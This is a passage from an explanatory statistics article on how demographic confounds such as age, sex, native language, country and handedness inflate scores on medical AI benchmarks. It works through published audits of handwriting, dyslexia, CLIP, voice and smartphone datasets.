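Batri and colleagues trained models on these drawings and acknowledge the age gap of almost 14 years as a potential confound. They argue that their image features measure tremor and shrinking handwriting, which differ from the normal effects of age, but concede that only age-matched controls could rule age out. Jenish and colleagues gave their model the images along with structured data, which included clinical and demographic data and measurements of the drawings. The part of the network that received only the structured data reached an accuracy of 88.5%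 on HandPD, and age was its second most influential input. Jenish and colleagues regard this as reassuring because age is a known risk factor for Parkinson's disease. However, the size of the age gap in HandPD depends on which healthy people its creators recruited, so it may not match the gap in a clinic.

The review *Handwriting as a Biomarker for Early Detection of Parkinson's and Alzheimer's Diseases* (Bensefia and Al Hashlamoun, 2026) reports that models for Parkinson's disease frequently exceed 95% accuracy on handwriting benchmarks. On HandPD, such a figure should be compared with the 80% accuracy that comes from labelling everyone as ill, and with how much sex and age could contribute.

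### Where the calculation can go wrong

The p-value from a chi-squared test is an approximation that becomes unreliable when expected counts are small. A common rule of thumb requires every expected count to be at least 5. HandPD's table for sex just meets this threshold, with a smallest expected count of 5.3. The table for handedness doesn't, because the expected number of left-handed controls is 18 × 7 / 92 = 1.4.

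Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by calculating the probability of every table with the same row and column totals. If the seven left-handers were scattered at random among the 92 people, there would be no left-handed controls 21% of the time, one 38% of the time and two 28% of the time. The researchers found two, which is unremarkable. Adding up the probabilities of all the tables that are no more likely than the observed one gives a p-value of 0.62, compared with 0.53 from chi-squared. For sex, Fisher's test gives about 0.0003 instead of 0.0001. Neither conclusion changes, but the choice of test could change the conclusion when a result is borderline.

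A large p-value does not show that recruitment was unbiased. With seven left-handers, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.3 to 10, which is compatible with a strong association in either direction. A significance test assesses whether the researchers' way of recruiting would keep producing an imbalance if they repeated it, which may not be what a benchmark's users need to know. A model can exploit an imbalance that arose by chance as well as any other, since random splits tend to preserve it. For judging scores on an existing benchmark, the V or AUC of the attribute in that dataset matters more than the p-value.

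Another common mistake is to count images instead of people. NewHandPD contains nine images from each of its 66 participants, or 594 in all. Counting people, the association between sex and diagnosis has a chi-squared of 1.8 and a p-value of 0.18. Counting images multiplies every cell by nine, so chi-squared rises to 16.3 and the p-value falls to about 0.00005, although no people have been added. V stays at 0.17 because the number of observations also grows ninefold. But counting records instead of people can also distort V when some people contribute more records than others, as one person with 306 recordings did in the Swedish COPD data.

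Batri and colleagues tested their image features in this way, treating the 594 drawings as independent, and reported p-values below 10⁻³³. They also split the data by drawing, so drawings by the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. They point out this second problem and recommend testing on people whose drawings the model has never seen.

The units in a dataset's documentation can also be inconsistent. The HandPD page lists 736 images, 72 from healthy people and 296 from patients, but those two numbers add up to 368, the count for the spirals or the meanders alone. According to the page, one person may also have several exam numbers, so counting exam numbers would overstate the number of people.

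Checking many attributes creates false alarms. If none of 20 attributes is associated with the label, and the tests are independent, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 for 20 attributes. The association between sex and the label in HandPD would remain significant even if the researchers had tested 100 attributes. But with a strict threshold, researchers can miss a moderate confound in a small dataset, so it is sensible to also rank the attributes by AUC and examine the highest-ranked ones first.

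The opposite problem is an association that no single-attribute table can show. Suppose that a study recruits the following people:

| | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Old men | 40 | 10 |
| Young women | 40 | 10 |
| Old women | 10 | 40 |
| Young men | 10 | 40 |

Half of the cases and half of the controls are old, so the table for age has a V of 0. The table for sex also has a V of 0. But classifying old men and young women as ill is correct for 160 of the 200 people. Perfect cancellation like this is unlikely in a real dataset, though partial versions could arise when researchers merge several sources with different recruitment rules. Tabulating combinations of attributes would reveal the pattern, but the cells quickly become too small to be useful. For example, HandPD has only two left-handed controls to divide by sex. A small model trained on all the attributes at once, known as a demographics-only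 baseline, can be used to look for combinations more efficiently.

### Native language in a dyslexia dataset

A small p-value is also easy to mistake for a large effect, especially in a large dataset. One such dataset comes from Dytective, an online test that screens for dyslexia in Spanish through 32 short language games. It has 3,644 participants, of whom 392 have dyslexia. It contains six measures for each game, such as clicks, hits and misses, for a total of 192. It also has four demographic columns: gender, age, whether Spanish is the person's native language, and other languages.

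Sudha and Murali (2026), in *GRAPHOS re-examined*, found that 24.74% of the 970 native Spanish speakers had dyslexia, compared with 5.68% of the 2,674 other participants. Those percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | Dyslexia | No dyslexia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 240 | 730 | 970 |
| Others | 152 | 2,522 | 2,674 |
| Total | 392 | 3,252 | 3,644 |

The same formulas as before give these results:

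| | HandPD, sex | Dytective, native language |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 3,644 |
| Chi-squared | 15.0 | 269 |
| p-value | about 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| Cramér's V | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Odds ratio | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Sudha and Murali report a chi-squared of 267.3, which matches the counts after a standard correction for small samples. The p-value for Dytective is smaller by a factor of about 10⁵⁶ because its dataset has 40 times as many people, but the association is weaker on every measure of effect size.

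V and AUC disagree about how much weaker it is. For a table with two rows and two columns,

V = (2 × AUC − 1) × √(*c*(1 − *c*) / (*a*(1 − *a*))),

where *c* is the share of cases in the dataset and *a* is the share of people with the attribute. V therefore depends on how many cases the researchers recruited for each control, while AUC does not. Only 11% of the Dytective participants have dyslexia, and this holds V down. Someone who set a fixed limit for V could overlook a confound in a dataset with few cases.

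As in HandPD, accuracy does not reveal the confound. Most people in both language groups do not have dyslexia, so the best guess from native language alone is "no dyslexia" for everyone, which is right 89% of the time.

Sudha and Murali found this confound while testing GRAPHOS, a system they had built that represents the relationships between the games as a network. They had originally claimed that GRAPHOS improved dyslexia screening, but after correcting errors in their evaluation they found no improvement, with an AUC of 0.8881 for GRAPHOS and 0.8883 for an ordinary classifier. When they checked which inputs the models depended on, the four demographic columns mattered more than all 192 game measures combined. Removing those four columns lowered the AUC from 0.839 to 0.730, and no other removal made a statistically significant difference.

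They then trained models on different sets of inputs and tested them on participants held back from training. For each model they chose the cut-off that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, and counted how many people without dyslexia it wrongly flagged in each language group:

| Inputs | AUC | False positives, native speakers | False positives, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and all four demographic columns | 0.838 | 30.1% | 2.5% |
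| The same without native language | 0.810 | 18.0% | 4.6% |
| Games only | 0.744 | 13.5% | 9.3% |
| Native language only | 0.70 | 100% | 0% |

The four demographic columns alone reached an AUC of 0.724, almost as high as the 0.744 from the games alone. Combining them raised the AUC to 0.838. The model achieved this by raising the estimated risk of every native speaker, because native speakers in this dataset have dyslexia more often. As a result, many native speakers without dyslexia crossed the cut-off and became false positives. The model detected only 35.5% of non-native speakers with dyslexia, compared with 62.5% of native speakers with dyslexia.

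A school system might have 1,000 native speakers and 1,000 other pupils, with dyslexia in 10% of each group. If the model's error rates stayed the same there, it would correctly flag about 63 native speakers and wrongly flag about 271. Among the other pupils, it would correctly flag about 36, wrongly flag about 23 and miss 64.

Leaving out the native-language column does not fully remove the difference, because performance on the games also varies with language background. The remaining demographic columns, particularly the one about other languages, may carry some of the same information. Age had no significant association with dyslexia on its own (p = 0.076), but it was the second most influential input, after native language. This is plausibly because a low score means something different for a young child than for a teenager. If so, age is a legitimate predictor, and a table of age against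 diagnosis could not have shown that.

The games do contain information about dyslexia. Sudha and Murali trained and tested models separately within each language group, so native language could not help prediction. The AUC was 0.785 among non-native speakers and 0.688 among native speakers. These figures are uncertain because the validation data include only 79 people with dyslexia across both groups. But they lie on either side of the 0.744 for the games in the pooled data, so the confound seems to have inflated mainly the scores of models that used the demographic columns. Sudha and Murali do not claim that any particular earlier result on Dytective is invalid, but they recommend that researchers who used those columns repeat their analysis within each language group.

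The reason for such a large difference between the two groups is less certain. Sudha and Murali consider a more than fourfold difference in the true rate of dyslexia implausible, and conclude that the people with a diagnosis came through different recruitment channels from the rest. They are probably right, but they infer this from the numbers, not from recruitment records. Teachers and clinicians may also attribute non-native speakers' reading problems to the new language and so diagnose dyslexia less often. In that case, some labels would be wrong, and a model would learn to repeat the missed diagnoses.

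The native-language column records 73% of the people taking a Spanish test as non-native speakers. This is odd, and the audit does not explain how the original questionnaire worded the question or how the file codes the answers. If the codes for yes and no were swapped, chi-squared, V and AUC would stay the same and the column would still be a confound, but every statement about which group has more diagnoses and more false alarms would have to be reversed. Anyone who uses the dataset should confirm the wording and coding before drawing conclusions about either group.

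### Tabulating predictions by group

The false-positive rates in the Dytective audit come from a different kind of contingency table. Among people with the same true label, it compares an attribute with the model's predictions instead of with the label. This can reveal a problem even when the benchmark contains equal numbers of people from each group.

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, used such tables to study CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They gave it 25,416 photographs of people from a benchmark called FACET and had it choose among 42 occupations. It was right 64.3% of the time. The photographs of doctors showed 180 men and 179 women, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

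| Photographs of doctors | Predicted doctor | Predicted nurse | Predicted other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 67 | 71 | 42 | 180 |
| Women | 24 | 140 | 15 | 179 |

CLIP recognised 37% of the male doctors but only 13% of the female doctors, and it misclassified 78% of the female doctors as nurses. It also misclassified 20% of the male nurses as doctors, compared with 3% of the female nurses. The benchmark has equal numbers of male and female doctors, so this pattern cannot come from an imbalance among its doctors. It most likely comes from CLIP's training data.

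Cramér's V for the table above is 0.39. Yasser and colleagues calculated it with a separate column for each predicted occupation and got 0.399. The agreement is reassuring because V tends to rise with the number of columns even when there is no association. With 359 photographs, chance alone would produce a V of around 0.23 if the predictions were spread over 20 occupations, but only about 0.07 with three columns. Merging the rare predictions into one column is therefore a useful check on any large table of this kind.

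With 42 occupations to test, about two would appear significant at the 5% level by chance. Yasser and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is less strict than dividing the threshold by the number of tests. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/42, the next with 0.05 × 2/42 and so on. It then counts as significant the largest p-value that falls below its limit and all the smaller ones. This aims to keep false findings to no more than 5% of those accepted, on average. After the correction, predictions differed significantly between men and women in 19 occupations, and between age groups in 7.

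A difference in predictions does not prove that the model used gender. Female doctors might more often be photographed in clothes or settings that CLIP associates with nurses. To investigate, Yasser and colleagues looked for components of the network, called attention heads, whose output resembled CLIP's representation of words such as "woman" or "man". They picked four of the 384 heads and replaced each one's output with its average over all the photographs, so that it no longer varied between images. CLIP then recognised 29.6% of the female doctors, up from 13.4%, while the share for men hardly changed. V for doctors fell from 0.399 to 0.212.

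But the change lowered accuracy for nurses by 5.4 percentage points. Some of CLIP's correct answers for nurses had apparently come from the same tendency to label women in medical settings as nurses.

This is better evidence than the table alone that CLIP relied on gender. But Yasser and colleagues chose the cut-offs for selecting heads by trying 2,400 combinations and keeping the one that most reduced V on the same photographs without lowering accuracy. As a control, they disabled random sets of four heads from the same layers, which left the overall association with gender almost unchanged. They did not search for the best random set, however, so the comparison somewhat favours the chosen heads. A test on new photographs would show how much of the improvement is real.

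Small groups limit these tables as much as they limit dataset tables. Yasser and colleagues required at least 20 photographs from each group within an occupation. This excluded non-binary people entirely, since they appeared in only 55 photographs, with no more than 10 in any occupation. Even 20 can be too few when the predictions are spread over dozens of columns. The largest difference by age was among guards, where CLIP recognised 89% of the young but only 45% of the 29 older ones. The most common wrong predictions for older guards were labourer and seller, with only three photographs and two respectively. Counting only right and wrong answers gives a more reliable table, in which the smallest expected count is 7.8. V is 0.24 and the p-value is about 10⁻⁸, so the difference in accuracy is very unlikely to be chance. There are still too few older guards to tell which occupations CLIP tends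 to confuse them with.

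## Comparing a model with one that sees only age and sex

A contingency table shows how well one attribute predicts the label. A demographics-only baseline, the small model trained on the recorded attributes alone, shows how well all of them predict it together. If researchers score this baseline on the same people as a model that analyses recordings or images, they can also see whether that model does any better.

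### How to run the comparison

The researchers first divide the people, not the recordings, into training and test groups. In five-fold cross-validation, they make five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, and rotate until every person has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on their recordings. If someone supplied several recordings, the researchers average that person's predictions so that each person counts once.

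They then train the baseline on the same five groups. Using the same groups matters in small datasets because a few unusual people can shift an AUC noticeably. The baseline is often a logistic regression, which gives each attribute a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. A plain logistic regression adds up separate effects of age and sex, so it would miss the pattern in the invented study, where old men and young women were ill but neither attribute predicted anything alone. A decision tree, or a regression with an extra term for the combination, would find that pattern.

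The next step is to compare the two AUCs with a paired test, such as the DeLong test. Both models score the same people, so their AUCs tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample, and ignoring this would usually overstate the uncertainty about their difference. For each patient, the DeLong test calculates the share of controls that a model ranks below that patient, and for each control, the share of patients ranked above it. It then uses the spread of these shares and their correlation between the two models to calculate a standard error for the difference in AUC.

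Finally, the researchers repeat the comparison among people of similar age, either by restricting the test to a narrow age band or by pairing each patient with a similar control (matched evaluation). If a model relied entirely on age, its score would fall towards 0.5, as would the baseline's.

### Age and voice in the Bridge2AI recordings

Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, followed this procedure with the Bridge2AI Voice Dataset, a public collection from 833 people at five clinical sites in the United States and Canada. The idea came from a 2025 training event where participants with no experience of voice research noticed the age confound within hours.

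The audit compared 106 people with Parkinson's disease and 73 with dementia against the same group of 148 controls. One of the controls had Parkinson's and counted as a patient in the Parkinson's comparison. Participants performed eight speech tasks, such as holding a vowel, reading a passage aloud and retelling a story. Shukla and colleagues trained an audio spectrogram transformer, a network with 86.4 million adjustable parameters that analyses a picture of how a sound's frequencies change over time. Its developers had already trained it on about two million general audio clips.

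The Parkinson's patients averaged 72.3 years and the dementia patients 74.9, but the controls averaged only about 44.8. The table gives the results for everyone and for two narrower age bands:

| | People | Age gap (years) | AUC, age alone | AUC, audio model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, all ages | 252 | 27.5 | 0.875 | 0.843 |
| Parkinson's, 55–85 | 151 | 4.1 | 0.655 | 0.805 |
| Parkinson's, 60–80 | 129 | 1.4 | 0.568 | 0.787 |
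| Dementia, all ages | 220 | 30.2 | 0.905 | 0.895 |
| Dementia, 55–85 | 121 | 6.3 | 0.727 | 0.839 |
| Dementia, 60–80 | 95 | 2.5 | 0.598 | 0.809 |

With all ages included, age alone scored slightly higher than the audio model for both conditions. Sex made little difference, with an AUC of 0.543 for Parkinson's on its own, and adding it to age lowered the baseline slightly, to 0.869. Simpler audio models did worse than the transformer, with AUCs from 0.585 to 0.821.

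The differences in performance between age and the audio transformer could easily be chance (p = 0.36 for Parkinson's and 0.75 for dementia), but this doesn't prove that the two are equally good. For Parkinson's, the 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of 0.088 for age to an advantage of 0.032 for the transformer. The comparison also gave the transformer an advantage that the baseline didn't have, because Shukla and colleagues decided when to stop training the transformer by checking its performance on the same people they later used to score it.

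Among people aged 60 to 80, age alone predicted Parkinson's at close to chance, while the audio model reached 0.787 (p = 0.001 for the difference). The model must therefore have used something besides age.

Shukla and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.843 to 0.787 to age confounding. That is plausible, but the two figures are averages over different patient-control pairs. The 84 patients and 45 controls aged 60 to 80 form 3,780 pairs, about a quarter of the roughly 15,500 in the full group. The published AUCs imply that age alone ranks about 97% of the remaining pairs correctly, and the audio model about 86%. So the audio model benefited much less from the age gap than it could have. The drop is also small compared with the uncertainty, since the confidence interval for 0.787 is 0.695 to 0.863.

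### Retrained, matched and US-only estimates

A test restricted to people aged 60 to 80 still uses a model that learned from much younger controls. Shukla and colleagues therefore made three further estimates for Parkinson's disease, each of which removes a different possible source of error:

| Estimate | AUC | People tested | Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted | 0.787 | 129 | All ages, both countries | Ages 60–80, both countries |
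| Retrained | 0.798 | 129 | Ages 60–80, both countries | Ages 60–80, both countries |
| US-only | 0.726 | 84 | All ages, both countries | Ages 60–80, US |
| Matched | 0.760 | 56 | All ages, both countries | Ages 60–80, US, matched on age and sex |

For the retrained estimate, they trained a new model only on people aged 60 to 80. With no young voices in its training data, it could not learn to treat them as healthy. Its AUC of 0.798 suggests that the 0.787 did not result from training on the wide age gap. However, 129 people are very few for a network of this size, and the AUC varied from 0.667 to 0.889 across the five test groups.

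The US-only estimate accounts for country, which the age-and-sex baseline leaves out. All 62 Canadians in the Parkinson's comparison were patients, so a model could use any trace of a Canadian accent, room or microphone to predict the diagnosis. Those cues cannot help when the model is tested only on Americans. The AUC was 0.779 for Americans of all ages and 0.726 for those aged 60 to 80.

For the matched estimate, Shukla and colleagues took the same Americans aged 60 to 80 and used age and sex to estimate each person's probability of being a patient (the propensity score). They paired each patient with the unused control whose score was closest, and dropped patients without a close enough match. This left 28 of the 39 patients, each with a control. In this sample, age alone had an AUC of 0.504, compared with 0.760 for the audio model (p = 0.02). Matching removes the small remaining differences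 in age and sex from the test, but it does not change what the model learned from the full group.

Shukla and colleagues consider the US-only figure of 0.726 the least confounded and recommend giving it the most weight. But the matched sample is also entirely American and is more tightly controlled for age and sex, so the case for relying on its figure of 0.760 is at least as strong. The two figures come from the same predictions, for overlapping groups of people. The audit gives no confidence interval for the 0.726, but a standard approximation gives about 0.62 to 0.84, which includes all the other estimates.

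Only the retrained estimate comes from a separate model, and that model was trained and tested on both countries. No estimate comes from a model trained without the age gap and tested without the Canadian confound. Such an estimate would have required training on the 84 Americans aged 60 to 80, or finding older Canadian controls.

### One control group and a country without controls

Shukla and colleagues count the Parkinson's and dementia results as one finding about this dataset because both comparisons use the same controls. The age gaps arise because these controls are young. If the controls had averaged 70 years old, age would have been a weak predictor of both conditions. Any peculiarity in how the sites recruited or recorded the controls would also affect both sets of results. Confirming the problem a second time would require another dataset, or at least another control group.

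Being Canadian predicts dementia better than it predicts Parkinson's in this dataset. The audit did not include country in its baseline, but the AUC for country alone can be estimated with the earlier formula for a yes/no attribute, the mean of sensitivity and specificity. Among people aged 60 to 80, 45 of the 84 Parkinson's patients and 48 of the 50 dementia patients were Canadian, while none of the controls were. Classifying every Canadian as ill and everyone else as healthy therefore gives an AUC of ½ (45/84 + 1) = 0.77 for Parkinson's and ½ (48/50 + 1) = 0.98 for dementia. Recognising the country could in principle account for nearly all of the audio model's performance on Parkinson's in this age band, and for all of its performance on dementia, where the AUC for country alone is higher than the model's.

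For Parkinson's, the American patients make it possible to check whether the audio model uses more than country. A model that used only country would score 0.5 among Americans, and the audio model scored 0.726. For dementia, the same check would rest on two American patients. Adjusting for country means comparing patients with controls from the same country, but Canada has no controls, so neither a statistical formula nor matching can supply the missing comparison. Shukla and colleagues therefore conclude that the dementia figure of 0.809 cannot be attributed to the disease.

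Even the US-only figures may be partly confounded by site. The public data do not identify the clinics, so differences in equipment or background noise between the American sites could still help the model.

### What equal scores leave open

A model with the same AUC as a demographics-only baseline may be using age, but it may also be right about different people. In the invented voice study from the start, the rule "old means ill" is right about 160 of 200 people. A model that detects only the disease, and is wrong about one person in five at every age, is also right about 160. Testing only old people would distinguish the two, because the model would still be right about 80% of the patients and 80% of the controls, while the age rule would call everyone ill.

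Averaging a model's predictions with the baseline's can also show whether the model uses information beyond age and sex. When Shukla and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the audio model and the age-and-sex baseline, the AUC rose to 0.924, higher than either alone. If the audio model had only estimated people's ages from their voices, averaging its predictions with those of a baseline given their actual ages should not have helped. The voice must therefore contain information about the label beyond age and sex. This contradicts the statement in the audit's discussion that the audio model adds no measurable discrimination beyond demographics in the full group.

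However, part of the improvement to 0.924 could come from cues to where the recording took place rather than from signs of Parkinson's disease. The baseline had no access to country, and labelling every Canadian as ill gives an AUC of about 0.79 across all ages.

The baseline helps readers judge how strongly a benchmark score supports a claim. An AUC of 0.843 cannot by itself support the claim that a model detects Parkinson's from the voice if age alone gives an AUC of 0.875. The baseline does not show whether a particular model relies on age, but researchers can investigate that with permutation tests and similar methods.

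### Other clues in the same recordings

Besides age and country, differences in which speech tasks people completed could have helped the model. When Shukla and colleagues used every available task instead of the selected eight, the AUC for Parkinson's rose to 0.942, and they suspect that these differences largely explain the improvement. If older or more impaired participants skipped certain tasks, or some tasks were given mainly to patients, the type of recording alone would help predict the diagnosis. Using only the eight selected tasks reduces this problem but may not remove it, because not everyone completed all eight.

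Shukla and colleagues also applied the trained models to an earlier release of the dataset, which represents the sounds with 201 frequency bands instead of 60, and the AUC fell to 0.618. They attribute the fall to the change in processing because nearly everyone in the earlier release also appears in the later one. But the comparison group changed as well. It contained 381 people without Parkinson's, and the later release has only 148 controls, so at least 233 of the 381 were not controls. Some presumably had other conditions that affect the voice, making them harder to distinguish from Parkinson's patients. The models performed badly under the changed conditions, but the test does not isolate the cause.

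### How often voice studies make the comparison

Shukla and colleagues reviewed 13 published studies that detect Parkinson's disease from the voice. Seven reported the ages of both patients and controls. None included a demographics-only baseline, and none tested its model within a restricted age range. (Elsewhere in the paper they write that fewer than half reported ages, but seven of 13 is slightly more than half.)

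The 13 were chosen as representative examples, not through a systematic search, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. But they show that a study can report ages without checking how well age predicts the diagnosis. Shukla and colleagues give the example of a 2021 web-based speech test by Rahman and colleagues, in which the patients were about eight years older than the controls. Rahman and colleagues acknowledged the confound and excluded everyone under 50, but did not test how well age predicted the diagnosis among those who remained.

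The audit recommends that every voice study report the ages of cases and controls, a demographics-only baseline on the same splits, and performance within a restricted age range. All three require very little computation, but the last can be difficult because a dataset with few older controls may leave too few people to test.

### Age selection in mPower

Researchers had made such comparisons years earlier with mPower, an iPhone study whose volunteers included many young healthy men. According to *Mixed-Response State-Space Model for Analyzing Multi-Dimensional Digital Phenotypes* (2023), 1,087 of the 6,805 people who completed its enrolment survey reported a Parkinson's diagnosis, 5,581 reported none and 137 did not answer. *Heterogeneous digital biomarker integration out-performs patient self-reports in predicting Parkinson's disease* reports that only 0.8% of participants aged 35 or under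 had a diagnosis. A model can therefore classify nearly all of these younger participants correctly by calling them healthy.

Schwab (2018), in *PhoneMD*, limited the analysis to 1,853 participants aged 45 or over and split them by person. The models used four phone tests, covering walking, voice, finger tapping and memory. The results on 347 held-out people were:

| Inputs | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
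|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.74 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Phone tests | 0.70 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Phone tests, age and gender | 0.85 | 0.81–0.89 |

Even with younger people excluded, age and gender predicted the diagnosis about as well as all four phone tests together. Combining the tests with age and gender worked better than using either alone, so the phone tests did contribute something. The Bridge2AI audit found the same pattern, and much the same happened when Sudha and Murali added demographic columns to the dyslexia games. But the abstract gives only the 0.85, which a reader could easily mistake for the performance of the phone tests alone.

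Sieberts and colleagues report that a model given only age and gender had an AUC of 0.627 in the public competition on mPower's walking data, which used age-matched controls. Of the 36 entries, 14 scored higher than this baseline, but only two were significantly better. The best reached 0.868. The test set was small, which made it hard for a moderately better entry to reach significance, so the other 34 may still have learned something about the disease. But without the baseline, an entry with an AUC of 0.62 would have looked like a modest success.

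A more recent study of mPower voices lacks such a baseline. In *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech*, Akhaddar, Plantinga and colleagues (2026) drew three subsets from mPower, each with equal numbers of patients and controls and of men and women. Their best model was right about 69% of the time on 690 people without age matching, 57% on 452 people aged 50 to 70, and 53% on 100 age-matched people. Age could explain much of the drop from 69% to 57%, although the second subset is also a third smaller than the first.

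The missing baseline matters for their main finding, that models detect Parkinson's better in women. On the largest subset, the best model's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was 83% for women and 54% for men. In the subset of 452 it was 61% and 52%, so most of the women's advantage disappeared. One possible explanation is that the age gap between patients and controls was larger among the women. Akhaddar and colleagues give average ages for each sex but not for patients and controls separately, so this explanation can't be checked from their published figures. Scoring an age-only model separately for men and women could settle the question.

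### The same person in training and test

Participants in mPower could repeat each task several times a day, and Bot and colleagues list 65,022 voice recordings from 5,826 people, an average of 11 each. If researchers split the recordings at random, most people who contributed several will appear in both the training and test sets. A model can then match a test recording to a voice from training and output that person's diagnosis. This is called identity leakage, or identity confounding.

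Chaibub Neto, Perumal and colleagues (2017), in *On the Analysis of Personalized Medication Response*, used a simple test to show that a model can recognize individual people instead of Parkinson's. They restricted the data to people aged 61 to 86, because mPower's controls were much younger than its patients, and selected 10 patients and 10 controls with 100 recordings each. They then shuffled the diagnoses between people, so each person's recordings still shared one label, but the labels no longer had anything to do with Parkinson's. When they split the recordings at random, the model predicted the shuffled labels about as well as the real ones, apparently because it had learned to tell the 20 people apart.

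In a larger analysis, *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on 11 patients and 11 controls who had each supplied at least 100 voice recordings. The AUCs for shuffled labels centred on 0.95, and the AUC for the real diagnoses fell in the middle of them, so the high score was no evidence that the model had learned anything about the disease. Finger tapping did somewhat better, with the real diagnoses giving a higher AUC than almost all the shuffled labels. The leakage weakened with more people and fewer recordings from each, but was still present with 240 people.

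All the participants in the 2019 analysis were men, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues had matched patients and controls exactly on age. Matching therefore does not protect against identity leakage. A demographics-only baseline may not expose the leakage either, because it will score near 0.5 in a matched sample and the leaking model will appear to beat it easily, so the procedure begins by splitting the data by person. The paper cites a review by Saeb and colleagues in which 28 of 62 diagnostic studies with repeated measurements had split the data by recording.

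Brenner, van Alen and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Parkinson’s Disease from Voice*, measured the effects of leakage and demographic imbalance on the same mPower voice data. They removed recordings until the remaining ones were balanced on diagnosis, gender and age. Since a smaller dataset can itself lower accuracy, they also removed the same number at random for comparison. For one set of voice features, the results were:

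| Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything, split by recording | 83.2% |
| Everything, split by person | 71.3% |
| Half the data, chosen at random | 70.2% |
| Half the data, balanced | 61.4% |
| A fifth of the data, chosen at random | 67.8% |
| A fifth of the data, balanced | 56.2% |

Splitting by person lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. Balancing demographics lowered it by another 9 points compared with a random half of the data, and by 12 compared with a random fifth. The second drop is not purely demographic, because Brenner and colleagues also evened out the numbers of patients and controls, so a model could no longer gain accuracy by favouring the larger group.

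These results make the highest published scores on mPower hard to interpret. *A mobile-assisted voice condition analysis system for Parkinson's disease*, the Spanish study with matched controls, lists accuracies of up to 96% from earlier studies of mPower voices and notes that those studies did not ensure a balance of age and sex. The 96% came from 18,210 recordings, at least three times the number of people who did the voice task. Unless the researchers kept all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set, identity leakage could also have raised the score.

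### Handedness and device type in a remote test

Age and sex are the usual baseline inputs because researchers routinely record them. In a test of hand movements, handedness and the type of computer might matter just as much. In *Quantifying device type and handedness biases*, Tumpa, Zawad and colleagues (2025) recorded both during a web-based test in which people traced lines with a mouse or trackpad and pressed keys when prompted. Of the 251 participants, 99 reported that they had Parkinson's disease or suspected it. The best model reached an AUC of 0.94 on held-out data.

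Tumpa and colleagues then compared groups using disparate impact, the share of one group that the model labels as ill divided by the same share for another group. It was 0.54 for left-handers relative to right-handers and 0.48 for Windows users relative to Mac users, so the model labelled the first group in each pair as ill about half as often as the second. They present these ratios as evidence of bias in the model.

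However, disparate impact also depends on how common the disease is in each group. If Parkinson's is half as common among left-handers as among right-handers in the data, even a model that makes no mistakes will have a disparate impact of 0.5. The published error rates suggest that the groups did differ in this way. The model detected 94% of the left-handers with Parkinson's and 98% of the right-handers with it, and correctly cleared 96% of the left-handers and 90% of the right-handers without it. These differences are too small to produce a ratio of 0.54 by themselves.

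The published error rates and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) imply that roughly 90% of the Mac users in the evaluated data had Parkinson's, compared with 40% of the Windows users. These proportions give a disparate impact of 0.48, which matches the published figure. They describe the data after Tumpa and colleagues had resampled it to even out the groups, so the original proportions may differ. But they point to a confound in the dataset, where using a Mac predicts the disease. Device type was also among the model's most influential inputs after the resampling.

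Race was also confounded with the diagnosis. According to the participant counts, 48 of the 99 people with known or suspected Parkinson's were not white, compared with 18 of the 152 others. Predicting the diagnosis from race alone therefore gives an AUC of about 0.68 in the original data. Tumpa and colleagues noticed the shortage of non-white people without the disease and corrected for it by repeating some of those people's records. A baseline trained on race, device, handedness, age and sex would have shown how much of the 0.94 these attributes could explain.

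The comparison by handedness includes 75 left-handers. A 30% test set would include about 22 of them, and about nine would have Parkinson's if the disease were as common among left-handers as among all participants. The study compared groups using cross-validation with resampling, which can repeat the same left-handers many times without adding new ones. With nine left-handed patients, one more missed diagnosis would lower the detection rate by 11 percentage points, which is more than the difference the study found between left- and right-handers.

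## Testing whether inputs and embeddings reveal the attribute

A demographics-only baseline receives each person's age and sex directly. A model that analyses drawings, scans or recordings has to infer them from the input, which is possible only if the input contains information about them. In the accuracy formula for the invented voice study, *r* is the chance of inferring a person's age group correctly. Researchers can estimate *r* by training a classifier to predict age group instead of the label.

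### How a probe works

A probe is a classifier of this kind that works on the embeddings of an already trained network. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run every input through it and save the embeddings.
3. Divide the people into a training group and a test group, keeping all the data from any one person together.
4. Train a linear classifier on the training group to predict the attribute. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and predicts, for example, "male" if the total is above a threshold.
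5. Score the classifier on the test group. Compare the result with the score for always guessing the most common value, and with the scores of the same classifier after shuffling the attribute labels.

The probe is linear because the last layer of most classification networks is also linear. If a linear probe can predict a person's sex from the embedding, the network's output layer could have used the same information. A more complex probe might predict sex from information that the output layer could not use.

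Shuffling the labels matters most in small datasets. An embedding often contains hundreds of numbers, and with only a few dozen people, a linear classifier can find weights that fit almost any labelling of the training group. Its score on the test group then depends partly on chance, and repeating the shuffle many times shows how high a score chance alone can produce. If each person supplied several inputs, the shuffle has to reassign labels by person rather than by input, as in Chaibub Neto and colleagues' test for identity leakage.

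### Replacing the last layer of a Parkinson's classifier

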